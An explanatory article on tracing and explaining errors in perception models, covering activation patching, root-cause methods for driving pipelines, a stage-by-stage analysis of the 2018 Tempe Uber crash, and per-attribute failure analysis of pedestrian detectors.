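# Tracing and explaining the errors of perception models

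## What it means to trace an error and what it means to explain it

A perception model is a trained neural network that turns sensor data into a description of a scene. The data may come from a camera, a medical scanner or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The description may be a label for a whole image, a box around each pedestrian or the outline of a tumour. Automated vehicles, driver-monitoring cameras and radiology software all rely on such models. Tracing an error means finding what it depended on, such as a dark street, a lack of cyclists in the training images or a particular software release. Explaining an error means giving an account of the computation inside the network that led from that image to that output. Investigators can often trace an error but may still be unable to explain it. Explanation usually requires different methods and different access to the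 model.

### Perception models and the chain they belong to

Computer-vision researchers divide perception into several tasks. Fraternali, Milani and colleagues (2022), who surveyed 29 tools for diagnosing errors, define classification as assigning a class label to an input, object detection as locating objects by drawing boxes around them, semantic segmentation as labeling every pixel, and object tracking as following each object through the frames of a video. A detector can go wrong in more ways than a classifier. It can box an object correctly but give it the wrong class, place the box badly, report one object twice, report an object where there is only background, or miss an object that is present. Even when a detector misses an object, the network has usually produced some output for it. Detectors typically give each candidate object a score, and the software discards candidates below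 a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would recover a pedestrian with a score of 0.45, but it would usually also admit more false alarms.

The network computes these scores in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, combines them using adjustable values called weights, and passes the results on. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. An embedding is a list of such numbers that represents an image or an object, and similar items have embeddings that lie close together. According to *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018), developers supply a dataset of inputs with the expected outputs, an architecture (the arrangement of layers), and a loss function, which gives a positive number for how wrong an output is. The weights are then set by training, not by hand, in small steps that lower the loss.

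A network can learn any regularity in its training data that lowers the loss, including one that is useless on other data. If every X-ray of one disease comes from a hospital that stamps a watermark on its films, a network can reach a low loss by relying on the watermark. It will then score well on test images from the same hospitals but fail on films without the watermark. A link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but not in general is called a spurious correlation.

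In a car, the perception model is one part of a longer chain. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical arrangement, in which sensors collect raw data and a localisation layer places the vehicle on a map. The perception module detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and velocities. A prediction module forecasts their movements over the next several seconds, a planning module chooses a trajectory, and a control layer converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. Tracking comes between detection and prediction, since forecasting a cyclist's movement requires matching the cyclist in this frame to the same cyclist in the previous one.

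Nebot and Berrio Perez say this modular design simplifies debugging because engineers can improve or replace one component at a time. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on combining camera and lidar data, reports that advocates of modular systems make the same argument, saying that errors are easier to attribute. It also reports the drawbacks that errors propagate and accumulate from stage to stage, and that the interfaces often carry only a few descriptors, such as position, velocity and acceleration. The planner cannot recover information that the detector leaves out of these descriptors.

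Manufacturers have been moving away from the classical chain. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (2024) replaced everything between the camera input and the vehicle's controls with a single neural network. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, describes a mixed design in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Its components exchange embeddings, but the system also produces objects, semantic attributes and road elements, which a separate layer on the vehicle can use to check the planned trajectory. An investigator can easily compare a list of boxes with the video of a crash, but not an embedding, which is a row of numbers without labels.

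### Three places to intervene

The arrangement fits in a short formula. Write x for the input, y for the output and θ for all the weights together. The model computes

y = f(x; θ), with θ = T(D),

where D is the training dataset and T is the training procedure. T covers the architecture and what Aravantinos and Diehl call the learning configuration: the loss, the settings of the training run, and details as small as the random seed and the versions of software and hardware. Between x and y lie the activations, written h.

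An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a system, made to see what depends on that part. An intervention can be made at three places in the formula.

An investigator can change the input x to look for scene causes, which are properties of the input whose change removes the error. If a detector misses a pedestrian on a dark street but finds her after the investigator brightens the image, darkness was a scene cause of the miss.

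An investigator can change D by adding missing examples or correcting mislabelled ones, then train again and run the new model on the original image. If the error disappears, the missing examples or wrong labels were a data cause. This comparison requires some care because training again with a different random seed can change individual outputs even when D stays the same.

An investigator can also leave x and θ alone and change h while the network runs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a compact formal version. A small network is a chain of equations,

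H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂),

with no randomness left once the input is fixed, and an intervention replaces one or more of these equations. The investigator can set a single unit to zero, or substitute a simpler formula for a group of units. In activation patching, the investigator records activations from a run that went well and inserts them into a run that went badly. For the pedestrian, that means running the network on a daytime image, storing some activations, and inserting them during the run on the dark image. Replacing the whole of H₂ would prove nothing, because Y depends on H₂ alone and the daytime output would return automatically. The test becomes informative when the investigator replaces a few units and the detection comes back. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats this kind of causal testing, in which researchers manipulate internal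 signals and measure the change in behaviour, as part of the method of its field. Mechanistic interpretability, the field in question, is the study of the internal mechanisms of trained networks.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) divide the subject in nearly the same way in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. They distinguish attribution of an output to input features, to training examples and to internal components, and argue that three research communities have been using the same techniques under different names. For example, covering part of an image with a grey square, removing one training example and retraining, and disturbing one neuron are all perturbations. These require very different amounts of computation. The grey square needs one more run of the model. Removing each of n training examples in turn requires retraining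 n times, and fully accounting for how the examples interact would require training on each of 2ⁿ subsets, so researchers use approximations such as influence functions.

Zhang and colleagues stress what the methods share, but for investigating errors, it matters more what a successful intervention shows. Suppose f(x; θ) is wrong and f(x′; θ) is right, where x′ is the brightened image. The error then depended on something that brightening changed. Many functions f satisfy both conditions, however, and they can differ in everything that happens between input and output. Retraining on a corrected dataset has the same limit, because it produces new weights that get this image right but does not show what the old weights were doing. Correcting the error by changing x or D therefore shows that the error depended on something in x or D, but not how the model produced it.

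Tracing an error means finding something outside the network's computation that the error depended on. Scene conditions and training data are the usual candidates. An error can also depend on a software release. Running the old and new releases on the same recording shows whether the update mattered, although an update changes thousands or millions of weights at once. Investigators can also trace an error to a processing stage by finding the first module whose output was wrong.

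An internal explanation is an account of the computation that turned a particular input into a particular output, tested by changing that computation. Without the test, the account may be only a plausible story. A test result alone, such as "silencing unit 212 removes the error", identifies a unit involved in the error but not what the unit does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) borrow from the philosophy of science the idea that a mechanism consists of parts and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. On that view, an investigator also has to say what unit 212 responds to and how later layers use it. Williams and colleagues add that a mechanism has no single correct level of description. One explanation may describe individual units and another whole groups of layers, and which is better depends on what the investigator wants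 to predict or change.

### An invented example: two detectors that fail at dusk

In an invented example, two pedestrian detectors each report a person when their score reaches 0.5. The scene has two relevant properties, the contrast c between the pedestrian and the background and the glare g from a street lamp. By day, c = 1 and g = 0. At dusk the light fades and the lamp comes on, so c = 0.4 and g = 1. Detector A computes its score as 0.9c, and detector B computes its score as 0.9 − 0.54g.

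| Scene | c | g | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 | 0 | 0.90, reported | 0.90, reported |
| Dusk | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36, missed | 0.36, missed |
| Dusk, image brightened | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81, reported | 0.36, missed |
| Dusk, lamp removed | 0.4 | 0 | 0.36, missed | 0.90, reported |

An investigator who compares day with dusk gets the same results for both detectors, to two decimal places. Each detector finds the pedestrian by day and misses her at dusk, so "dusk" is a correct trace for both. But detector A fails because there is too little contrast, while detector B does not use contrast and fails because of the lamp. Brightening the images would fix A but not B.

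So one traced cause fits several mechanisms. Williams and colleagues write that researchers often look inside networks because many algorithms can solve a given task, so success at the task does not reveal which one the network uses. The example shows that failure does not reveal it either.

The table also supports the more hopeful conclusion that an investigator can tell A from B without looking inside either network, by testing separately the two changes that "dusk" combines. Williams and colleagues defend this kind of work against those who regard it as inferior to internal analysis. They argue that careful studies of edge cases and patterns of breakdown can reveal behaviour that distinguishes one algorithm from another.

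It is hard to know which properties to vary. Suppose a third detector, C, has the score 0.9 − 0.9g(1 − c), so that glare lowers the score only where contrast is low. Like A and B, it scores 0.90 by day and 0.36 at dusk. Brightening the image to c = 0.9 raises its score to 0.81, as it does for A. An investigator who tried only brightening would conclude that low contrast alone caused C's error. Removing the lamp raises C to 0.90 and leaves A at 0.36, but only someone who already suspected the lamp would try it. Real scenes have far more than two properties, and many of them have no name.

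Intervening on activations is another way to tell the detectors apart. Suppose that A and B each contain one unit whose activation equals the contrast c and another whose activation equals the glare g. Patching the daytime value of the contrast unit into the dusk run raises A's score from 0.36 to 0.90 and leaves B's unchanged, while patching the glare unit raises B's score and leaves A's unchanged. This works even on a recording of a crash, when nobody can switch off the lamp. B's contrast unit plays no part in its score, but someone who only read the activations would find contrast represented in both networks and might blame it for both failures. This is why the definition of an internal explanation includes a test.

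### What others mean by the same words

None of this vocabulary is standard. The most widely cited official definitions in the United States come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is now revising its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. In the framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability how it reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the decision means to the user. NIST describes explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, which is close to internal explanation. It discusses attributing decisions to subsets of the training data under accountability and transparency, so a data cause belongs with "what happened". That division matches the one between explaining and tracing fairly well. NIST's use of "interpretability"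 differs from that in the research literature, where mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal mechanisms that NIST assigns to explainability. Fraternali and colleagues call the difference between the two terms subtle, and Williams and colleagues use them interchangeably.

For software engineers, traceability means keeping records that link requirements to code. The simplest example Aravantinos and Diehl give is a comment above a function that names the requirement the function fulfils. Such links help engineers find errors. Code without a requirement may introduce unwanted behaviour, and a requirement without code often means that somebody forgot to implement it. Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, developers refine each requirement until a programmer could write the code from it with no further information.

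Aravantinos and Diehl argue that this refinement generally fails for neural networks, because engineers resort to a network when they have been unable to divide the task into programmable steps. They propose instead to trace requirements to the training dataset, the architecture and the learning configuration. A requirement such as "recognise obstacles in an urban context" applies to every image in an urban dataset, so it cannot be used to justify any particular image. They therefore add a list of situations, such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and link each image to an entry on it. Such records make causal tracing possible, because changing D and retraining requires knowing which D produced the weights. The records alone do not establish a cause. If those for detector B contained no images under "dusk", that would suggest a data cause, but only retraining could confirm it.

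Safety engineers who test vision systems speak of root causes. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2024) define the root cause of a failure as the underlying reason for an incorrect prediction, and they look for it in the characteristics of the input images. In one of their examples, a network that monitors which car seats are occupied misclassifies child seats with a bag in them, and the bag is the root cause. In the terms used above, the bag is a scene cause, and the word "root" should not suggest that the error has no deeper cause. They group failing images by similarity so that engineers can recognise what the images have in common, and they call this a method of explanation. One variant computes the groups from activity inside the network, but its result is still a description of images.

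The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 comes nearer to separating cause from mechanism. It concerns hazards that arise from functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings in a system's specification or performance (ISO, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, 2022). *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the standards association ASAM, describes a triggering condition as a condition of the driving scenario that initiates a system reaction and may lead to a hazardous event. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle passing parked cars. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in an occluded area, and the functional insufficiency is that the vehicle cannot correctly predict the behaviour of occluded pedestrians. The two terms usefully separate conditions in the world from shortcomings in the system, but the insufficiency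 describes what the vehicle cannot do and does not identify which computation is at fault. Detectors A and B would both be recorded with dusk as the triggering condition and unreliable detection at dusk as the functional insufficiency.

### Whether a good trace is enough

Many engineers would reply that this is all they need. The work of Attaoui and colleagues is a good example. Once engineers know that bags in child seats cause errors, they can estimate how common such bags are and how much harm the errors do (here, a false alarm but no hazard). They can retrain the network with more images of objects in child seats and, if that fails, add a radar sensor. They can do all this without knowing what the network computes, and they can check the outcome on new images. The radar is the strongest part of the argument because its signal does not pass through the faulty network, and it would help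 both detector A and detector B.

The clearest statement of the contrary view is *Explainability First!* (Borg, 2019), a short position paper by Markus Borg, a software engineer who worked on safety certification for automotive vision. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is adequately safe, and it relies mainly on a set of complete links from safety requirements to code and tests. Borg asks what happens when such a link ends in a neural network with hundreds of millions of weights. He considers stopping at the code that calls the network, at the architecture, at the weights or at individual training examples, and suspects that assessors may want several of these. His main complaint is that engineers cannot analyse when a network will fail to generalise, and he concludes that they must find ways to explain why such systems are safe before anyone certifies them. He does not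 test his argument with an experiment. The evaluation by Attaoui and colleagues measured how well their groups of images matched causes that the researchers had planted in advance. This is evidence about finding scene causes, but it does not settle whether a scene cause is sufficient for a lasting repair.

The two views diverge when the invented detectors are used in conditions that have not been tested. On a bright afternoon with a strong reflection in the lens (c = 1, g = 1), detector A scores 0.90 and detector B scores 0.36. On an unlit country road at dusk (c = 0.4, g = 0), A scores 0.36 and B scores 0.90. An engineer who relied on the trace "dusk" would trust both detectors in the afternoon and neither on the country road, which is right for A but wrong for B in both places. The trace is as good as an explanation within the conditions already tested, but beyond them it works only if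 the named cause happens to match the quantity that the network uses.

How much an engineer needs to know about an error therefore depends on the repair and on what the engineer claims it will achieve. Adding an independent sensor or banning driving at dusk requires little more than a trace, provided the trace is not too narrow. Brightening the image acts on one particular route to the error, and the claim that a retrained network will now handle glare it has never encountered also depends on the route. In both cases, the engineer must either know the route or test widely enough to make up for not knowing it. Fraternali and colleagues call black-box diagnosis and examining the network's internals complementary. In practice, an investigation nearly always begins with black-box diagnosis, since anyone with the recordings can attempt it, while patching an activation requires the weights.

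## Following an error through the processing stages: the 2018 Tempe crash

Recordings are more useful when they include what each software stage passed to the next, because an investigator can then look for the stage at which the description of the scene went wrong. An unusually detailed public example comes from Tempe, Arizona, where a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a pedestrian on 18 March 2018. The *Vehicle Automation Report* by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) contains the technical findings, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) adds its analysis and conclusions.

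At 9:58 that evening, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a road lit by streetlights, where there was no crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until about one second before the impact. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The software's errors were only part of what went wrong, but the log records them almost step by step.

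### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber gave the investigators the driving system's logged data and a playback of the sensor information, from which they built a timeline. The system could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian or a bicyclist, or as "other" if it was unknown. It also predicted a path for each object. These are its outputs for the woman:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
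|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane |
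| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's own lane, fully in its path |

In its earlier report the NTSB printed "unknown" for the label at 1.5 seconds, which means the same as "other".

Radar detected the woman when she was about 350 feet away, and the system tracked her until the impact, so the error was not a missed detection. But the system never labelled her a pedestrian, and none of its predicted paths had her walking across the road.

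At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer right around what it had classified as a stationary object. At 1.2 seconds, that manoeuvre was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph, and braked only after the impact. The car had already been slowing slightly, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

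### How changing labels kept the car from braking

A wrong label need not lead to a crash, since a car should avoid bicycles and unidentified objects as well as pedestrians. The labels mattered in Uber's system because of how the prediction stage used them.

That stage used an object's class and its tracking history, the series of positions where the sensors had found it. The system assigned the object a goal based on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for instance, the goal was generally to travel along that lane. The history could correct this assumption by showing that the object kept moving sideways. But whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded its history and treated it as a new object. After each change, the system had only one position for the woman, which wasn't enough to show which way she was moving.

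The system assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It assumed that they would stay where they were and disregarded them unless they were already in the car's path. As the labels alternated, the system treated the woman alternately as a stationary object beside the car's lane and as a vehicle moving along the next lane, neither of which called for braking.

The system also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because Uber's design made no provision for people crossing mid-block. The NTSB counts this among the reasons for the wrong prediction, but the rule could not apply directly to someone the system never labelled a pedestrian. Even without a goal, the system could predict a mid-block crossing from a person's observed velocity if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. A steady and correct label might therefore have been enough for a correct prediction, even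 under the old rules.

The one-second delay came from Uber's rule for emergencies. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) of more than 5 m/s³. When the system detected one, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. If the car could still avoid the collision after that second, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed. If it could not, the system alerted the operator and slowed gently, rather than braking hard just to reduce the impact.

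Because these rules are explicit, we can estimate how much the delay mattered. When the emergency began, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking that builds up to 7 m/s² at 5 m/s³ takes 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, longer than the 1.2 seconds that remained. If the system had braked at once within those limits, the car would still have reached the woman at roughly 35 mph. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber adopted later, the speed would have been below 25 mph. This calculation ignores brake lag and the chance that she would have walked clear in the extra time. Even so, it suggests that the failure to predict her path over the preceding four seconds mattered more than the delay.

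### What Uber changed, and what its replay showed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then the system kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. Uber had removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when it would only lessen an impact. It also left on Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, which had been off during the Tempe tests, partly because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies. Uber also put a second operator back in the car.

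When the investigators asked what difference the technical changes would have made, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that the new version labelled the woman a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It also predicted that she would cross in front of the car, and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

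Uber ran this test itself, and the new software contained what the NTSB called "other changes" beyond those described above. The result shows that the crash depended on something that differed between the two versions. To find out which difference mattered, Uber would have had to restore the March software and change one rule at a time, for instance by making it keep the tracking history. The NTSB's account of the software changes does not mention such a test.

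Volvo simulated how its standard safety systems would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it tested Volvo's braking logic but not its perception. Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom provided better evidence about the complete system by driving a standard XC90 towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. According to the NTSB, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

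### Why the labels were wrong

Investigators traced the failure to brake back through the prediction and braking rules to the changing labels. They did not establish why the software labelled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and later as a bicycle.

The NTSB gives two reasons why the system did not label her a pedestrian: she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not account for jaywalking, and identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. The jaywalking explanation accounts for the wrong predicted path better than the wrong label. According to the same report, the system could identify pedestrians and could predict mid-block crossings for those it classified continuously, so a person away from a crosswalk could evidently receive the label. Even if her location did count against "pedestrian", that would not explain why the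 system chose "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds and "bicycle" at 2.6.

Neither the *Vehicle Automation Report* nor the final report's sections on the driving system describe the classifier's architecture, its training data or the scores it gave to the classes it rejected. Several explanations are compatible with the log. The training data may have contained too few people pushing bicycles (a data cause), or the pedestrian's outline may have changed as she moved relative to the lidar (a scene cause). Some of the label changes may have come from the way the system combined three kinds of sensor, rather than from a network, because its priority scheme favoured certain tracking methods and recent observations. The cameras may have contributed little, since the forward camera's recording does not show her until about two seconds before impact and the table attributes every label to radar or lidar.

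In the September replay, the new software labelled the pedestrian correctly, but the published list of changes does not include retraining or replacing the classifier. The improvement may have come from the new way of combining sensor information, or from a change that Uber did not specify. The public record does not include an explanation of how the original software produced the wrong label.

### Replacing one stage's output

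Comparing a log with the real scene reveals the first stage whose output was wrong. That stage is not always responsible for the final error, because a later stage may correct its mistake or make a new one. To test whether a stage is responsible, an investigator replays the recorded input, checks that the failure happens again, replaces that stage's output with the correct one and lets the later stages run. If the final error disappears, it depended on the replaced output. If the error persists, a later stage or a parallel branch must also be at fault.

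Wang, Zhou and colleagues automated this procedure in *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (2025) and applied it to Autoware and Apollo, two open-source driving systems that combine camera and lidar data. Autoware's largest perception pipeline has ten modules, including separate camera and lidar detectors, a program that groups nearby lidar points into objects, several fusion steps and a tracker. The researchers represented the pipeline as a graph with arrows from each module to the modules that use its output. For every module, they recorded four possible faults: a missing object, a ghost object, a wrong class, and a wrong position, size or speed.

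The graph shows which faults could have caused which others, and interventions then test these candidates. Where several branches meet at a fusion module, the method starts by correcting the shortest branch. If the fused output recovers, the method keeps that branch as a candidate and rules out the others. Otherwise, it rules out that branch and keeps the fusion module and the remaining branches as candidates. Within a single chain, the method corrects the first half of the modules together, checks whether the failure persists, and continues with smaller groups. Modules in these systems communicate by publishing messages, so the software can substitute a corrected message without rewriting the module. In simulation, the correct values come from the simulator, which tracks the position of every object. For a physical car, Wang and colleagues take them from recorded event logs.

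The method reached an average F1 score of 95.4% on seven groups of real faults taken from Autoware bug reports, compared with 75.0% for the best of three earlier methods. F1 combines the share of blamed modules that were at fault with the share of faulty modules that the method found. The method needed about three interventions and less than five minutes per failure. On artificially injected faults, it scored 96.7% when there was one fault and 88.6% when there were several.

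A pedestrian may go unreported because two parallel branches both missed her, and repairing either branch may be enough. Wang and colleagues calculated the headline score of 95.4% by comparing the method's answer with whichever of these causal paths it matched best. When they scored it against the faulty modules on all paths, F1 fell to 78% in the pipeline with camera and lidar and to 67% in the one with two lidar branches. The headline score is therefore reliable for an engineer who wants any workable repair, but not for one who needs a complete list of faults.

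The team also drove a test car around a small community, where it failed to report a pedestrian standing close to a parked car 13 metres ahead. The analysis traced the error to the module that groups lidar points. Correcting that module's output made the pedestrian appear in the final result.

Such a finding explains more when developers can read what is inside the module. In one Autoware bug, the car failed to detect a truck ahead. On one branch, a module that estimates the shapes of objects had a maximum size for trucks that was set too low. Once the analysis had identified the module, developers could read the setting, understand the error and correct the limit. On the other branch, a neural network had failed to report the truck, and the analysis identified the network but not the computation inside it that went wrong.

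The method also assumes that each fault on a causal path is sufficient to produce the failure, so the failure persists until all of them are corrected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that faults might cause a failure only in combination, but they found no such case in their systems. Tempe looks like one, although it involved prediction as well as perception. The labels kept changing, and the system discarded the tracking history each time. Each fault was harmful because of the other, so correcting either might have prevented the crash. A search that stops when the failure disappears would identify only the fault it corrected first as a cause.

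### Testing stages when the correct output is unknown

Substitution requires someone to supply the correct output. This takes a lot of work for thousands of recordings, and the correct output is sometimes debatable. Even in Tempe, an engineer would have to decide whether a person pushing a bicycle is a "pedestrian" or a "bicyclist". In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) avoid this problem by checking whether each component behaves consistently. They applied their framework to an autonomous rail-inspection system made up of several neural networks, and report that it allowed a finer analysis of robustness than measuring only the final output.

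The tests use metamorphic relations, rules about how an output should respond to a change in the input. For example, if a tester adds artificial fog to an image, a detector should keep a suitable subset of its detections and add no spurious objects. For bounding boxes, the rule sets a minimum overlap between the boxes found before and after the change. Nobody has to label the image. Each component i receives a score Sᵢ of 1 if it satisfies all its rules and 0 otherwise. The system's score S is the product of the component scores, so a single violation reduces it to 0.

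The framework also logs which components ran and in what order. Chowdhury and D'Souza warn against simply blaming the first component to break a rule, because a subtler error further upstream may have satisfied an incomplete set of rules. They therefore calculate a failure contribution for each component over many images and perturbations:

FCᵢ = (number of tests in which component i breaks a rule and S = 0) / (number of tests in which S = 0).

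If the system fails 200 tests and the detector breaks a rule in 150 of them, the detector's contribution is 0.75. Engineers can use this score to decide where to look, but it is weaker evidence than a substitution. Any violation by a component makes S equal to 0 by definition, so the score alone ranks components by how often they break their own rules. A detector that fails because of an upstream error gets the same score as one that fails independently.

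A network can also be consistent but wrong. If it labels a pedestrian as a vehicle both with and without fog, it satisfies the rule that fog should not change the label. The Tempe system, however, would have failed a simple rule that an object should keep its class from one moment to the next. Checking this rule would have exposed the unstable labels without anyone having to know which label was right.

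### When the fault lies after perception, or there are no separate stages

The Tempe error began in perception, but the error behind Waymo's flooded-road recall of May 2026 appears to have begun later. Waymo issued the recall after reports that its software had recognised the flooding and slowed down, but kept driving. If that account is complete, the fault lay in how the planner responded, so neither a perfect perception output nor more training images of flooded roads would have fixed it. An investigator would still need to check what the planner received, because a correct description such as "water ahead" may not be enough to decide whether to stop if it does not indicate depth.

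An investigator can distinguish seeing the water from deciding to drive through it only if the system handles them in separate stages. A single network that maps sensor data directly to steering and braking has no intermediate list of objects for an investigator to correct. Its activations can still be logged, but nobody can write down the correct embedding of a woman pushing a bicycle. Wang and colleagues restrict their method to systems in which each sensor branch produces its own list of objects, which excludes systems that combine raw data or internal features.

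An investigator can still replay a run and change the input when the system is a single network. They can also patch in activations from a successful run, but must find a comparable run and work out what the copied numbers represent. After a crash like the one in Tempe, an investigator could see the sensor data and the late braking in such a system's ordinary log, but not whether the network had failed to detect the woman, misidentified her or misjudged her path. Some designs, including Waymo's, retain readable intermediate outputs partly for this reason.

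### What has to be on record

Replaying a failure requires the original sensor input and the exact software version, including its settings and the sensor calibration. The logged intermediate outputs show which stage went wrong, and a faithful replay should reproduce them before anyone changes anything. Timing differences can prevent the replay from matching the log. When Wang and colleagues substitute a message, they publish it at the same rate as the original and keep the simulator and driving software synchronised. Testing whether the training data caused the error also requires a record of which version of the data was used.

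The Tempe investigators had most of these records. The *Vehicle Automation Report* identifies the software as version 2018.071.3p1 and dates the last sensor calibration to five days before the crash. Uber supplied the intermediate outputs and still had the sensor data when it tested its new software months later. The report does not identify the training data, so a reader can follow the labels through the system but cannot trace them back to that data.

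In the European Union, Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify when a system presents a risk or has been substantially modified, and must support monitoring after it enters use. Providers, broadly the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, must build in this capability. Both providers and deployers, the organisations that use the system, must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

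*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as certain kinds of biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by listed EU safety laws. Article 12 does not directly cover most road vehicles, because the Act leaves their requirements to vehicle-approval law. Even where the article applies, it does not expressly require a log of intermediate outputs, so a provider could record that a system failed but too little to find the stage responsible.

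## Finding the scenes in which a model fails

The Tempe log covers one woman on one night, so investigators cannot tell from it whether the software would have mislabelled most people pushing bicycles or only her. To answer such questions, they run a model on thousands of images for which they know the correct output and look for what the failures have in common. An error slice is a group of inputs that share a describable property and on which the model errs unusually often. The shared property is a candidate scene cause, but finding the slice does not show that the property is responsible for the errors.

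### Failure rates by known attribute

Grouping errors requires a rule for what counts as one. For detectors, the usual rule compares the reported box b with the true box g by their intersection over union,

IoU(b, g) = area(b ∩ g) / area(b ∪ g),

which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Evaluators commonly accept a match at 0.5. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to one side scores exactly 0.5. If it sits slightly further off, the count records both a false alarm and a missed detection, although the network clearly responded to the pedestrian. Finer schemes avoid this. TIDE, one of the tools that Fraternali and colleagues surveyed, keeps badly placed boxes apart from missed objects and has a further category for boxes that are both badly placed and wrongly classified. Some tools also calculate how much each type of error lowers the overall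 score.

Investigators can then compare failure rates across attributes of the scene. These attributes come from extra annotations that are not used in training. Fraternali and colleagues credit Dollar and colleagues with an early version from 2009, which broke down pedestrian detection results by the size and shape of the bounding box and by whether the person was partly hidden.

In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) extended the breakdown to individual joints. They used street images from 31 European cities, with annotations marking 17 points on each body, from ankles to eyes, and whether each point was visible. They tested five detectors built for pedestrians and three versions of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector, on 194,909 pedestrians. They measured the miss rate, which is the number of missed pedestrians divided by the number present. For each joint,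 they took the miss rate for pedestrians whose joint was hidden and subtracted the miss rate for those whose joint was visible.

With a score threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. The miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, 12.2 points higher when a shoulder, elbow or wrist was hidden, and 4.7 points higher when an eye, an ear or the nose was hidden. For a hidden knee, the difference was about 7 points in Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate of the eight, but about 34 points in the larger YOLO model.

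Posture mattered too, though less. The detectors missed pedestrians more often when their legs were straight and close together than when they were apart or bent (by 6.8 points). They also missed people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, more often than people seen from behind (by 6.3 points) or from the front (by 3.0 points). When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis on pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall, every posture gap stayed in the same direction, so small, distant figures do not explain the pattern.

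The differences between joints are harder to interpret. A typical pedestrian with hidden ankles is standing behind a parked car, which probably also hides the knees and hips. The annotations also count a joint as hidden when the person's own body hides it. Many of the hidden eyes must therefore belong to people facing away from the camera, and the detectors found those people slightly more often than people facing it. Part of the contrast between legs and head may come from comparing people behind cars with people facing away.

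### Grouping failures when nobody has named the attribute

Breaking errors down by attribute covers only the attributes that someone thought to annotate, and few datasets record, for example, whether a child seat contains a bag. Slice discovery methods therefore start from the images. They compute an embedding of each image and cluster the embeddings, using the model's errors to decide which images or clusters to examine. A person or a language model then describes what the images in a cluster share, and the description can be tested on new images.

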